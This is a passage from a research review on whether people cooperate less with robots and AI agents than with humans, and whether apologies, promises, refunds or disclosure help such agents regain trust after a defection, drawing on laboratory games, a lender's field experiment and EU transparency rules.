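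Silence may also have had an effect. The partner had just greeted the student by voice but said nothing after the bad news. Students may have found this cold or awkward, especially from a partner who had taken their money. If so, part of the measured benefit of speaking came from avoiding an unpleasant silence, and a neutral remark, with no apology or appeal, might have had some of the same effect. The experiment had no group that heard such a remark.

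An experimenter in a control room pressed a button to start the robot, which then followed a fixed programme, so it could not answer a student who doubted the story about the wrong key. The benefit of the fixed script was that every student in the same situation heard the same words from the robot. The PhD students used the same scripts, but their natural voices and expressions might account for some of the human advantage. Maggioni and Rossignoli note that NAO is still far from reproducing the pitch and expressiveness of a human voice.

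### An earlier plan and related tests

A registration filed before the experiment suggests that the experiment's purpose changed. In *Trusting Again*, Maggioni and Rossignoli (2019) planned a study at the same university in which a NAO or a human would defect against half of the students who had cooperated. The partner would then explain itself and ask all of these students for forgiveness. The main outcome was the difference in later cooperation between robot and human partners, and the researchers did not mention a silent group. If this was an early version of the Milan experiment, they had not registered the effect of speech, its clearest finding, as an outcome. This makes replication more important, but it is no reason to reject the finding, because the researchers chose at random which partners spoke.

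The registration also helps explain why the comparison between robots and humans is so imprecise. The planned sample was 700 to 1,000 students, based on an assumed standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 in their choices. But a yes-or-no choice has a standard deviation of 0.5 when people split evenly, so with 700 students the study could reliably detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more, not the 4 to 6 points in the plan. The pandemic then stopped data collection in February 2020 and again in March 2021, when only 490 students had played a second round.

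Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest tests use emotional displays instead of apologies and appeals, and their results are less encouraging. In *People's dispositional cooperative tendencies towards robots* (Hsieh and Cross, 2022), 60 people played repeated games with small robots that displayed anger or sadness, and the displays did not change cooperation in the ways the researchers had predicted. The paper also describes an experiment by Kayukawa and colleagues in which a NAO showed anger when the participant exploited it, shame when it exploited the participant, and sadness when both lost. These reactions resemble the three Milan scripts, but they did not increase cooperation. With only 14 participants, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in Milan.

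A team that had studied young men's brain activity around a robot wrote in Fortune (August 2026) that it wanted to examine whether robots can repair trust by admitting a mistake, apologising or signalling good intentions.

### A moral reminder or a response to a social partner?

Maggioni and Rossignoli propose two explanations for why the robot's words worked. A robot that comments sensibly on what has just happened may seem more human, so people treat it more as they would a person. The words may also remind people that cooperating is the decent thing to do, much as reminders of the Ten Commandments or an honour code can encourage honesty. Simply hearing the robot talk can't explain the effect, because it also greeted the students to whom it later said nothing.

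If speaking works by making a partner seem more human, it should help the robot more than the human, who already seems human, and narrow the gap between partners. A moral reminder should work about equally well from either partner and leave the gap unchanged. The interaction estimate of 2.8 points is closer to what a reminder would produce, but its confidence interval easily includes both possibilities.

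The online questionnaire asked students how robots behave with people, and most answered either that a robot adapts to the person or that it carries out a fixed list of commands. Speech by the robot raised cooperation by about 16 points among students who thought robots adapt and by about 35 points among the others. If people respond to a talking robot as a social partner, we might expect the opposite pattern. But the difference of 19 points has a standard error of 19, so it is weak evidence against the social explanation.

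To separate the two explanations, Maggioni and Rossignoli suggest having the words come from somewhere other than the partner. The recorded voice that gave the instructions in their experiment, called the game director, could comment on the disappointing result while the robot stayed silent. If cooperation rose as much as it did when the robot spoke, a reminder would be enough, while a smaller rise would mean that the source of the words matters.

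The words may also have changed what students expected the partner to do, an explanation that neither of theirs covers and that the second result wouldn't rule out. In the apology, the robot said the defection was an accident and promised more care, and in the expression of regret it proposed cooperating in the next round. A game director can't apologise or make a promise on the robot's behalf, so a weaker effect from the recorded voice could mean either that students respond socially to a talking robot or that they believe what it tells them about its next move.

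Researchers could measure this directly by asking students, after the spoken reaction and before the second round, how likely the partner is to cooperate. They could also have the robot itself remind students, without an excuse or promise, that both players would have earned €6 by cooperating. A third option is to let the robot defect again. A moral reminder might still have some effect after a second defection, but Schweitzer and colleagues' results suggest that another promise would have very little.

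## What differs between a robot in the room and a software agent?

The robot in Milan stood in front of the students, spoke aloud and followed a fixed script. A purchasing agent that writes to a supplier has no body, voice or face, but it can hold a conversation, keep records of past deals and work with many suppliers at once. Any of these differences might change how people respond after a defection. In experiments that varied some of them and kept the rest constant, a humanlike body made less difference than one might expect.

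### The same promise from a robot, a woman and a box

*Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* (Cominelli, Feri and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct comparison. At the University of Pisa, 162 people each played a trust game once, with one of three partners: FACE, a robot with a realistic woman's face; a computer box that lit up and played sound; or an actress who wore the robot's hair and clothes and kept her face still. All three spoke the same sentences in the actress's voice, and the robot and the box made their decisions with the same software. Participants could see which partner they were playing with.

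The participant could end the game with €5 for each player or trust the partner. A trusted partner could take €14 and leave the participant with nothing, or take €10 and roll a die that gave the participant a five-in-six chance of €12. Trusting therefore earns the participant more on average than ending the game if the partner is more than 50 percent likely to roll. Before choosing, the participant heard either a promise to roll or a message without a promise, such as a wish of good luck.

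| Partner | Trusted without a promise | Trusted after a promise | Trusted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 76% | 84% | 80% |
| Human | 54% | 68% | 60% |
| Box | 74% | 79% | 77% |

The promise made no significant difference to trust in the robot, the actress or the box. Cominelli and colleagues then divided participants by how human they had rated their partner. Among those who gave the robot a relatively high rating, 100 percent trusted it after a promise and 85 percent without one. The corresponding figures were 86 and 53 percent for the actress, and 79 and 80 percent for the box. The researchers conclude that a robot's promise raises trust only among people who see the robot as very similar to a human.

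For the robot, that conclusion depends on two people who refused to trust it. All ten participants in the high-rating group who heard a promise trusted the robot, as did 11 of the 13 who heard none. The paper reports a one-sided p-value of 0.097 from one test and 0.000 from another, which reshuffles the data. But randomly reshuffling the 23 choices puts both refusals in the group without a promise 31 percent of the time. Participants also rated the robot after choosing, so trusting it may have made it seem more human.

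The comparison between the robot and the box is more useful. The robot's face and body added 3 percentage points to trust, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −12 to 18. Skin measurements showed that participants were more aroused in front of the robot than in front of the box, but they didn't trust it noticeably more. The box was also in the room and had a woman's voice, so this comparison doesn't test the effects of presence or speech. The experiment also tested promises from partners that had not yet defected.

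Participants trusted the human least, which is the opposite of a machine penalty. But the human was an actress who had been told to behave stiffly, so she is a poor stand-in for an ordinary human partner.

### Does it help to be in the room?

Balliet's meta-analysis found that face-to-face discussion between people raises cooperation much more than written messages do. A robot in the room might have the same advantage over a text-based agent, but *Too good to be true* (2024) gives a reason to doubt it. In its experiment, a human or a robot offered people a free cookie, either in person or on a screen. Physical presence multiplied the odds that people would accept the human's offer by about 5.5. For the robot, the published coefficients imply a factor of only 1.6, which was not significant. The difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.005). Accepting a cookie is very different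 from cooperating in a repeated game, but few experiments vary physical presence for both human and robot partners.

Other studies do find effects of a robot's presence. *The effect of anime character's facial expressions and eye blinking* describes an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people were more willing to carry out unusual requests from a robot in the room than from one on video. It also describes work by Correia and colleagues, whose participants judged a selfish agent more harshly, and a generous one more favourably, when it had no body. If Correia's result holds in repeated games, a software agent may lose more goodwill than a robot by defecting and gain more by cooperating.

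Robots face the machine penalty even when they are physically present. Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues (2016), in *Reciprocity in Human-Robot Interaction*, had 60 people in New Zealand sit across a table from either a NAO robot or a man who posed as another participant. Each person played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against Tit-for-Tat and ten against random moves, with what seemed to be a different partner each time. The robots and the men followed the same rules. Participants cooperated in 42 percent of rounds with robots and 58 percent with humans (p = 0.011). That 17-point gap is within the 11 to 23 points that Blonski and colleagues found for a program with no body. Money may have contributed to the gap, because the experimenter collected the robot's coins.

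### Reciprocity and generosity

Sandoval and colleagues also report that people reciprocated equally with robots and humans. They counted a reciprocation whenever a participant's move matched the partner's previous one, and found 5.3 per game with robots and 5.1 with humans. But a ten-round game has only nine opportunities to match, and someone who ignored a partner's random moves would match about half the time by chance. Participants with random partners matched 4.7 times. Against Tit-for-Tat, a person who defects in every round matches eight times out of nine without responding to the partner at all. The similar totals are therefore weak evidence that people reciprocate a robot's moves as they do a human's.

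Hsieh, Chaudhury and Cross (2023), in *Human–Robot Cooperation in Economic Games*, looked more closely at how people respond to a robot's moves. They had 70 people play 20 rounds with Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot with a small screen for a face. Each participant played with the same Cozmo throughout, and it cooperated in ten rounds chosen at random. Half of the participants played a version that rewarded cooperation relatively well, and they cooperated in 40 percent of rounds. The other half played a version that rewarded it less and cooperated in 34 percent. The experiment had no human or software partner for comparison.

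Hsieh and colleagues conclude that people showed strong reciprocity towards the robot, but their coefficients support this in only one version of the game. In that version, where the rewards for cooperating were higher, the estimated chance of a person cooperating was 42 percent after the robot had cooperated and 30 percent after it had defected. In the other version, the figures were 28 and 30 percent. The difference between the versions could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

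As the robot's score rose, participants with low scores cooperated less and participants with high scores cooperated more. Some explained that they had built up a lead before they felt comfortable sharing. Hsieh and colleagues also offer the simpler explanation that two high scores are a sign of earlier mutual cooperation, and people carried on with what had worked. The difference matters for repair because people who reciprocate will respond once a machine starts cooperating again, but people who are generous only when ahead are less likely to, since the machine has just taken their points.

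Of the 70 participants, 56 thought that Cozmo was following a strategy, and 24 of those thought it was responding to their own moves. People who see a plan in random moves may also see bad intent in a genuine mistake, which would make it harder for a machine to convince them that a defection was an accident. We don't know whether people would see as much intent in a text-based agent's moves.

### Faces, voices and gestures

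Virtual faces let experimenters change a partner's label without changing what appears on the screen. In *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch told participants that the face belonged to either another person or a computer agent. Everyone played 20 rounds against the same program, which opened with a defection and then played Tit-for-Tat. Some faces smiled after mutual cooperation and looked guilty after the program exploited the participant, while others did the reverse.

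| What participants were told | Cooperated with the cooperative face | Cooperated with the competitive face |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 73% | 55% |
| A computer agent | 64% | 54% |

The cooperative face raised cooperation significantly when people thought it was a human's, but not when they thought it was an agent's. De Melo and colleagues take this as evidence of a bias against agents. But as in Milan, testing for a bias requires comparing the two effects directly, and the cooperative face raised cooperation by only 8 points more under the human label (95 percent confidence interval about −15 to 31). The analysis also left out a third of the 126 participants because their games did not produce both expressions, although the researchers say that including them gives the same pattern.

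The displays had a clearer effect than the label, as they did in de Melo and Terada's much larger experiment. A face can therefore influence people even when the agent has no physical body.

Results with physical robots conflict. Kayukawa and colleagues found no benefit from a NAO robot displaying anger, shame and sadness in their very small experiment. A later experiment in Japan tested similar displays on 57 students. NAO can't move its face, so it used its limbs, eye colour and short phrases. Students cooperated with it in 57 percent of rounds, compared with 46 percent when it showed no emotion, although it chose its moves by the same rule in both cases. After exploiting a student, the robot said sorry as well as looking ashamed, so its movements may not account for the whole difference.

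Hsieh and Cross used Cozmo robots that came closer to reproaching participants, showing anger or sadness when the participant defected and the robot cooperated. Participants cooperated in 25 percent of rounds with the angry robot and 30 percent with the sad one, a difference that missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. They cooperated in 37 percent of rounds with a robot that showed no emotion, but everyone played that robot first, so the lower cooperation with the emotional robots may have come from playing longer.

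The emotional displays were also hard to interpret. Only two-thirds of participants described the angry robot as angry, and about half described the sad one as sad. A software agent can at least state its objection plainly in a written message.

A robot's displays of emotion can also make people less cooperative and more anxious. Becker, Rueda and colleagues (2023), in *The Emotional Dilemma*, had 41 people play 16 rounds with a humanoid robot called NICO. In each round, the two players entrusted coins to each other and then chose whether to return them. Returned coins doubled in value for their owner. The robot returned the coins in every round except the eighth. Participants returned its coins 71 percent of the time if it expressed joy and sadness and 82 percent if it stayed neutral, and they felt more anxious with the emotional robot. The difference in return rates is less certain than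 the published p-value of 0.001 suggests, because the test appears to treat each person's 16 choices as if they came from 16 people.

After its one defection, NICO admitted that it had perhaps tried too hard to maximise its coins and said it should not do so again. People who played the neutral robot then cut the coins they entrusted from 8.0 to 6.0 on average. But participants kept returning the robot's coins about as often as before. They had become more careful but no less fair, which a standard Prisoner's Dilemma can't show because caution and unfairness both lead to the same choice. None of the robots stayed silent after defecting, so we can't tell whether the admission helped.

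Making an agent seem more alive does not always increase cooperation. Ghafurian, Budnarain and Hoey (2019), in *Improving Humanness of Virtual Agents and Users' Cooperation through Emotions*, report that people cooperated more with a virtual agent when it seemed more human. But people cooperated less with NICO's emotional version than with its neutral one, even though the emotional version seemed more animated.

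### Novelty, onlookers and identity

These studies also differ in features that none of them varied deliberately, such as the novelty of the partner. In Sandoval and colleagues' experiment, 17 of the 30 people who played a robot had never interacted with one before. After each Prisoner's Dilemma, participants also proposed how to divide $2. They offered humans an equal split 53 times out of 60 and robots 43 times out of 60, and some said they had tried different offers just to see how the robot would react. The same curiosity could make people defect against a robot. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has less reason to experiment, so part of the penalty for robots may not apply to software agents.

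An experimenter nearby might have the opposite effect, if people behave better when they think someone is watching. Sandoval and colleagues had a referee at the table. Hsieh and Cross kept the experimenter outside the room, and de Melo and Terada made participants anonymous even to the researchers. Comparing cooperation rates across these experiments can't isolate the onlooker's effect, because they differ in too many other ways. A supplier dealing with a software agent has no referee present, but the agent's owner may be able to read every message.

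A robot's body also gives it an identity. Sandoval and colleagues put stickers on one of their two NAO robots so that participants would treat it as a separate player. Hsieh and Cross used a red Cozmo and a blue one with different names, and the Japanese team changed their robot's clothes. The researchers assumed that people link a machine's past behavior to its appearance. With a software agent, people have to link that behavior to a name, an account or a company.

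### What text-based agents have that these robots lacked

The speaking robots used prepared phrases, so they couldn't answer a participant who doubted an apology. A language model can explain what happened, reply to objections and negotiate compensation. One chat before play raised cooperation with GPT-5.2 by 35 points, though it usually took place before anyone had defected.

A partner doesn't seem to need a humanlike body for conversation to increase giving. In *The effect of conversation on altruism*, Maalouly, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024) had people divide money with a partner, talk with that partner and then divide money again. The partner was a human, an android or a loudspeaker, and each represented future generations. People gave more after the conversation, and the three partners did not differ significantly. Everyone had a conversation, so some of the increase could have come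 from playing a second time. The partner also had no chance to defect.

A text-based agent can also remember earlier dealings, whereas these robots responded at most to moves within the current game. If an agent forgot the previous quarter, it could not retaliate, and if it cooperated anyway, a supplier would earn most by defecting every time. Memory lets the agent follow Tit-for-Tat, which removes that temptation. It also lets the agent keep a promise from last quarter or accept a round of penance it owes, although memory could also sustain a grudge.

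Many copies of a software agent may work under one name. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people carry expectations from one partner to the next, and this carry-over should be stronger when the next partner has the same name. That would give the agent's owner a reason to prevent defections. With payoffs of 30, 37, 17 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.8, one defection gains 7 points, while each relationship that starts in mutual defection instead of cooperation loses 65. An 11 percent chance of spoiling one other relationship cancels the gain. Suppliers who know this have more reason to believe the agent's promises. But a supplier who discovers that the agent accepts any excuse can tell the others, and the trick may work on every copy.

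The table shows how each difference would probably affect people's cooperation if a text-based agent replaced a robot.

| Difference | Did these experiments vary it? | Probable effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| No humanlike body | Yes, in a one-shot trust game | Little change |
| No physical presence | Yes, with gifts and requests | Little change or somewhat less cooperation |
| Writing instead of a voice | No | Unclear; writing is weaker than face-to-face talk between people |
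| No face or gestures | Yes, with conflicting results | Somewhat less cooperation if the displays would have been friendly and clear |
| Less novelty | No | Perhaps more cooperation |
| No experimenter nearby | No | Perhaps less cooperation |
| Free conversation | Yes, mostly before any defection | More cooperation |
| Memory of earlier dealings | No | More cooperation if the agent retaliates and then forgives |
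| Many copies under one name | No | Could go either way |

The entries without an experiment are inferences from the payoffs or from how people treat each other. Where researchers varied a feature, they rarely did so after a defection. The Pisa design could fill part of that gap if the partner defected first and then apologised through a robot, a loudspeaker or a written message, with a silent version of each for comparison. The new experiment would need many more people. In Milan, the robot's words raised cooperation by 25 points, and researchers would need roughly 500 people in each group to detect reliably that writing had halved that benefit.

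## Do the results carry over to deployed AI agents?

The machine penalty probably carries over to some deployed agents, but there is very little field evidence on whether an agent can regain people's cooperation after defecting against them. The most informative field study, from a Chinese lender, tested the reverse case, in which customers had missed a payment and either a machine or a person tried to persuade them to pay. The machine was less successful, and the negative effect lasted long after human callers took over.

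### Where people already deal with such agents

Supplier negotiation is the best-documented commercial case. Pactum says that more than 50 large companies use its agents and that Honeywell has run over 2,500 negotiations with them. A Harvard Business Review article quoted by ProcureCon Supply Chain reports that the chatbot in Walmart's pilot reached agreement with 64 percent of the 100 small suppliers invited. Walmart saved 1.5 percent on average and gained 35 more days to pay. Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that Walmart now uses the agents at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts.

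Suppliers seem to like the arrangement. FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that about 75 percent preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, and Pactum puts the figure at 82 percent for a later campaign on payment terms. But people can like an agent and still cooperate less with it, as they did with Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents. A supplier may also accept late payment because Walmart is too big to refuse. These figures measure deals and preferences, not whether suppliers are as honest with the agent as with a human buyer or how they respond when it breaks a promise.

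The evidence is thinner for shopping, customer disputes and traffic. Larridin, which tracks companies' use of AI, dates Walmart's checkout inside ChatGPT to October 2025, but how human sellers treat a shopper's agent is still a question for laboratory studies. For customer disputes, the closest field evidence is an experiment by Abeler and colleagues in which an emailed apology worked better than money, but it did not involve an AI agent. In traffic, Wang and colleagues cite evidence of drivers denying driverless cars the right of way. These drivers rarely meet the same car twice, but they may meet the same fleet every day and can learn that its cars always brake. This resembles a repeated game with an unconditional cooperator, except that the car has no chance to complain afterwards.

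### A field experiment with late payers

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a large online lender whose human and AI callers phoned borrowers who had missed a payment. The AI spoke in a voice that borrowers could easily recognise as synthetic. It sorted their replies into seven categories and answered from a script, asking for payment within two hours and warning of late fees and a damaged credit record.

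Each month the lender took a random tenth of its larger new cases and split them in half. Human callers handled one half throughout, while the AI handled the other until the fifth day after the due date, when humans took over. Choi and colleagues compared how much of the overdue amount each group had repaid, discounting later payments.

| Time since the due date | Shortfall in the group that the AI called first |
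|---|---|
| 5 days | 12 percentage points |
| 10 days | 2 points |
| 30 days | 0.8 points |
| 1 year | Still close to 0.8 points |

Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late on each of their next 12 monthly payments. A weak first call from a human, such as a beginner, cost the lender money for only a few days. This suggests that the lasting damage came from something about the AI, not just from a weak first call.

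In the first conversation, the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI than with a human. Borrowers who made a promise to the AI were also less likely to keep it. Wang and colleagues likewise found in the laboratory that people broke agreements with AI agents more often than agreements with each other.

The human and AI callers also differed in skill, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of being a machine. Humans phoned almost once more per day, and their conversations lasted 31 seconds longer. A 2021 upgrade that mainly improved the AI's understanding of speech raised its early collections by 3 points, so skill matters. The data on new cases end in 2022, and a current language model would hold a much better conversation than the scripted AI in the experiment. The results show that a recognisable and fairly clumsy machine has trouble getting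 defectors to cooperate again, which is some evidence against relying on automated reproaches. Every group received calls, so the experiment can't show how much the AI's calls achieved.

### When a language model decides for someone else

Most deployed agents act on someone's behalf. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) studied a language model in that role. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five one-shot games for money and 647 tried to tell human decisions from AI ones. In every game, one of the two players had support from ChatGPT (January 2023 version). If ChatGPT made that player's decision, the player still received the earnings.

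The researchers varied how the decision was delegated to ChatGPT and what the other player knew about it. In some groups, a coin toss determined whether ChatGPT decided for the supported player, and in others the supported player chose whether to delegate. In both cases, the other player made two choices, one to apply if the partner's move came from a human and one if it came from ChatGPT. In the remaining groups, the supported player could delegate secretly, and the other player made a single choice without knowing who had decided.

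The table shows how people played when they knew who was deciding.

| Choice | ChatGPT decided for the partner | The partner decided |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 56% |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 70% | 76% |
| Trusted the partner with money | 62% | 74% |
| Returned to a partner who had trusted them, out of 6 points | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Offered when dividing 10 points | 4.53 | 4.81 |
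| Picked the most popular of five options when both gained by matching | 60% | 69% |

All six differences are statistically significant. A human bore the loss in every case, so the 7-point gap in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't be due to participants believing that the money goes to nobody. That gap is close to the 6 points von Schenk and colleagues found when a person received the machine's earnings. Participants who had already used ChatGPT reacted no differently from the rest, and letting players personalise its decisions by answering seven questions about their preferences did not help.

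When people did not know whether they faced a human or ChatGPT, they played as if they faced a human. They scored 0.71 on an index of how much a person's choices benefited both players, compared with 0.69 towards known humans and 0.65 towards known AI. They did this even though they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT often. Others delegated 41 percent of decisions, compared with 38 percent when delegation was open.

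So people in this experiment reacted when they knew an AI was involved, but not when it was only a possibility. The format may have exaggerated the difference, because people who knew made two choices side by side, which invites treating the two partners differently, while those who were uncertain made only one. However, the penalty may be larger for deployed agents than the averages suggest, because companies that deploy agents always choose to delegate. Without personalisation, the gap on the index was 0.04 when chance had handed the decision to ChatGPT and 0.08 when the partner had chosen to delegate.

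Delegating also lowered the delegator's own score. ChatGPT always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two cooperators earned 5 points each, two defectors earned 3 each, and a lone defector earned 8 while the partner earned 1. Against people who cooperate 49 percent of the time, an agent that always cooperates earns about 3.0 points on average, and its partners earn about 6.5. Two people who each cooperate 56 percent of the time earn about 4.4 each.

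Participants did not see the results between games. Dvorak and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in repeated interactions, where people could find out that the AI is more cooperative than they feared.

### What people must now be told

In the European Union, a company can't avoid the penalty by hiding that its agent is an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act but not this duty. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) likewise reports that the amendment deferred only certain obligations within Article 50. One of these, the duty to mark AI-generated content, took effect on 2 December 2026 for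 systems already on the market in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 (2026) name agents that negotiate or conclude contracts, make purchases or manage correspondence. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for, no later than the first contact. This duty also covers dealings with a person who represents a company, such as a supplier's sales manager. It does not apply if it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with an AI.

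Choi and colleagues describe a study by Luo and colleagues in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as skilled humans did, but their success rate fell by 80 percent if they began by saying they were AI. Naming the AI's owner might soften this reaction, since people would then know that somebody stands to lose.

The rules allow the uncertain case in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment. If an employee uses AI to draft a message, properly reviews it and sends it, the recipient is not interacting directly with the AI, so Article 50 does not require the company to mention it. A company could therefore keep its customers' goodwill by having staff review and send the agent's apologies, but the mere possibility of human review does not exempt it from disclosing the AI.

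### Laboratory and deployment, condition by condition

The table compares a typical laboratory game with a deployed agent and gives the most likely direction of each effect.

| Condition | Laboratory | Deployed agent | Machine penalty | Effect of verbal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from the agent's earnings | Often nobody, or participants are not told | A company or client | Shrinks | Grows if a person bears the loss |
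| Stakes | Usually a few dollars | A debt, a refund, a contract | May shrink | Shrinks for words alone |
| Length of the relationship | Minutes | Months or years | Could go either way | Grows for a first offence, shrinks for repeated ones |
| Memory | The current game | Possibly every past deal | Shrinks if the agent retaliates and forgives | Grows if it keeps its promises |
| Disclosure | A clear label, sometimes false | A clear label in the EU, except for reviewed drafts | Grows with the label | Unclear |
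| Exit to another partner | Usually none | Easy for shoppers, hard for dependent suppliers | Grows at first, then shrinks if the agent behaves well | Shrinks if people leave before they see a change |
| Apparent cause of a defection | The partner's own choice | An error, a policy or the owner's instruction | Unclear | Grows for an error, shrinks for a policy |

The first entry has the best support, which comes from von Schenk and colleagues' experiment. However, Karpus and colleagues' results suggest that people may have less sympathy for a company than for a fellow participant.

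Higher stakes alone don't change the choice of someone who cares only about money, because multiplying every payoff by 1,000 leaves the break-even belief at 27 percent. But they do increase the money a person gives up by acting on guilt. If guilt protects human partners more than machines, people should treat the two more alike as the stakes rise, mainly by treating humans worse. This is an inference. The penalty against machines clearly persists at everyday amounts, since the median overdue payment at the Chinese lender was about $92.

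The evidence on longer relationships conflicts. Blonski and colleagues' participants seemed to grow warier of machines with practice, and the lender's borrowers were still paying late a year after a few days of AI calls. But both groups had little chance to learn that the machine was a better partner than a human. For verbal repair, the best guide is Arechar and colleagues' finding that a second excuse in a row rarely works, since an agent that serves someone for years will need many excuses. The entry on memory is based mostly on payoffs, because even GPT-5.2 in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment retained nothing from one game to the next.

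Labelling a partner as an AI lowers cooperation in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment and in the large repeated games, but the label's effect on verbal repair is harder to judge. In the Milan study, a visible robot's words helped about as much as a human's, but at the Chinese lender, a recognisable machine was much worse than a human at getting people to pay.

Few of the laboratory games let people leave a partner. Yaomin Jiang (2025) reports three experiments, with 975 participants, in which people chose between human partners and more generous bots. When the bots' identity was hidden, people did not favour them, because they attributed the bots' good behaviour to humans and the humans' worse behaviour to bots. Disclosing which partners were bots made people less likely to pick them at first, but people learned how each type behaved, and the bots gradually outcompeted the humans. This is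 the most encouraging result for an agent that discloses it is an AI, but it depends on people choosing the agent often enough to learn how it behaves.

The last condition matters most for repair, and researchers have hardly studied it. If an agent charges a customer twice, the customer may see a software error, a company policy of overcharging whoever doesn't check, or an instruction to overcharge this customer in particular. In Fischbacher and Utikal's games between people, apologies work better when the harm could plausibly be an accident, so an apology should help most when the customer sees a software error. But Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people blame machines more than humans for mistakes, which may leave the agent with more to repair. If the cause is a policy, the agent's regret doesn't matter because the agent can't change the policy. A promise from the company would mean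 more, and because of the duty to name the owner, the customer at least knows whom to ask for one.

### What is an apology worth when an agent can send millions?

An apology is informative only if offenders who will reform apologise more often than those who won't. Suppose a victim believes there is a 20 percent chance that an offender will cooperate from now on. Suppose also that 80 percent of human offenders who will reform apologise, and 40 percent of those who won't. Out of 100 offenders, 48 apologise, and 16 of those will reform. An apology raises the victim's confidence to 16 / 48, or 33 percent, which is above the 27 percent at which cooperating breaks even in the game with payoffs of 30, 37, 17 and 0. If an AI agent apologises after every defection, whatever it will do next, its apology leaves the victim's confidence at 20 percent, and the victim should keep defecting.

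A refund, like penance, can show whether an offender means to cooperate when words no longer do. In the same game, with a continuation probability of 0.8, winning back trust is worth 20 points to an offender who plans to cheat again and 65 to one who means to cooperate, so only the second gains by returning the 30 points that the victim lost. A refund suits a company better than penance because the customer can keep the money.

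A refund is a weaker deterrent when an agent serves many customers, because the company pays only those who complain. One defection followed by an apology that the victim accepts gains 7 points, so a 30-point refund cancels the gain only if at least 23 percent of victims claim it. But if the agent refunds everyone who asks, customers who discover this can invent grievances. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models conceded too much compared with human negotiators, though it was an evaluation of models and not a field study.

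*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest reason to think that a deployed agent's words will still influence people. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with language models or humans. The models changed people's views on policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and a chat with a professional canvasser raised them by 7 pence.

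The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, the models made 12 and did no better than the debaters. People were also poor at noticing false claims. An agent explaining a late delivery could therefore offer more reasons than a human clerk would, and the customer might accept the bad ones too.

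Even so, these experiments did not test repair. The models had not harmed anyone, and participants did not deal with them again, so no promise could be broken. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to an AI, though EU rules would now require most deployed agents to disclose this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive, whereas in Luo and colleagues' study of a Chinese lender's sales calls, disclosure cut purchases by 80 percent. The difference may have as much to do with the newer models' ability as with the label.

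The effects also faded, and about four and a half months later neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A persuasive apology may well win an agent one more chance, which is valuable if it then behaves well. If it breaks its promise and defects again, Schweitzer and colleagues' results suggest that another promise will do little to restore the customer's trust.

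### Do dealings with bots change how people treat each other?

How people treat machines may also affect other people. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) ran two experiments with 4,171 Americans. Each person played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a program labeled as either a human or a bot, then ten rounds with a new, human partner. The program always cooperated, always defected, moved at random or played Tit-for-Tat, and its label did not affect which rule it followed.

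People cooperated less with the supposed bots than with the supposed humans, and they exploited bots that always cooperated more than "humans" who did the same. But they were more patient with bots that always defected, and by round 7 of the first experiment they cooperated more with such a bot than with a "human" who also always defected. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people were trying to coax the bot into cooperating, or that they tolerate behavior from a bot that they would resent from a person. Either explanation would mean that a deployed agent has a little more time to make amends.

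People who had played a bot then cooperated less with their new human partner. Their odds of cooperating were 52 percent lower in the first experiment and 26 percent lower in the second. For someone who would otherwise cooperate half the time, a 26 percent drop in the odds means cooperating about 43 percent of the time. The second estimate is more believable. In the first experiment, people who had played a bot were more likely to suspect that their human partner was also a bot, and the researchers paired people from the same condition, so two discouraged players could discourage each other further. In the second, the researchers paired people at random, and suspicion no longer differed between conditions. Both estimates adjust for how people had played with the first partner, which the label had already influenced, so the size of the total effect is uncertain.

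The first partner's behavior also affected how people treated the next one, to a similar degree whether the first was labeled "bot" or "human". In the second experiment, people whose first partner had played Tit-for-Tat started with nearly twice the odds of cooperating as people whose first partner had moved at random, but this difference disappeared by about the fifth round. A first partner that always defected reduced cooperation later in the game, and that effect lasted. When the estimates are combined, people were initially more cooperative after a Tit-for-Tat bot than after a random "human", but less cooperative than after a Tit-for-Tat "human".

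Participants reported less empathy for a bot before the game began, and this statistically accounted for part of the spillover. The bots were silent, and nobody told participants what happened to the bots' earnings, so an agent that talks and names its owner might do less harm. Mutzner and colleagues found no such spillover from four-member groups that included one AI. In the field evidence from the Chinese lender, the harm from the AI's calls persisted when humans took over the calling, which is closer to Harrell and Traeger's result.
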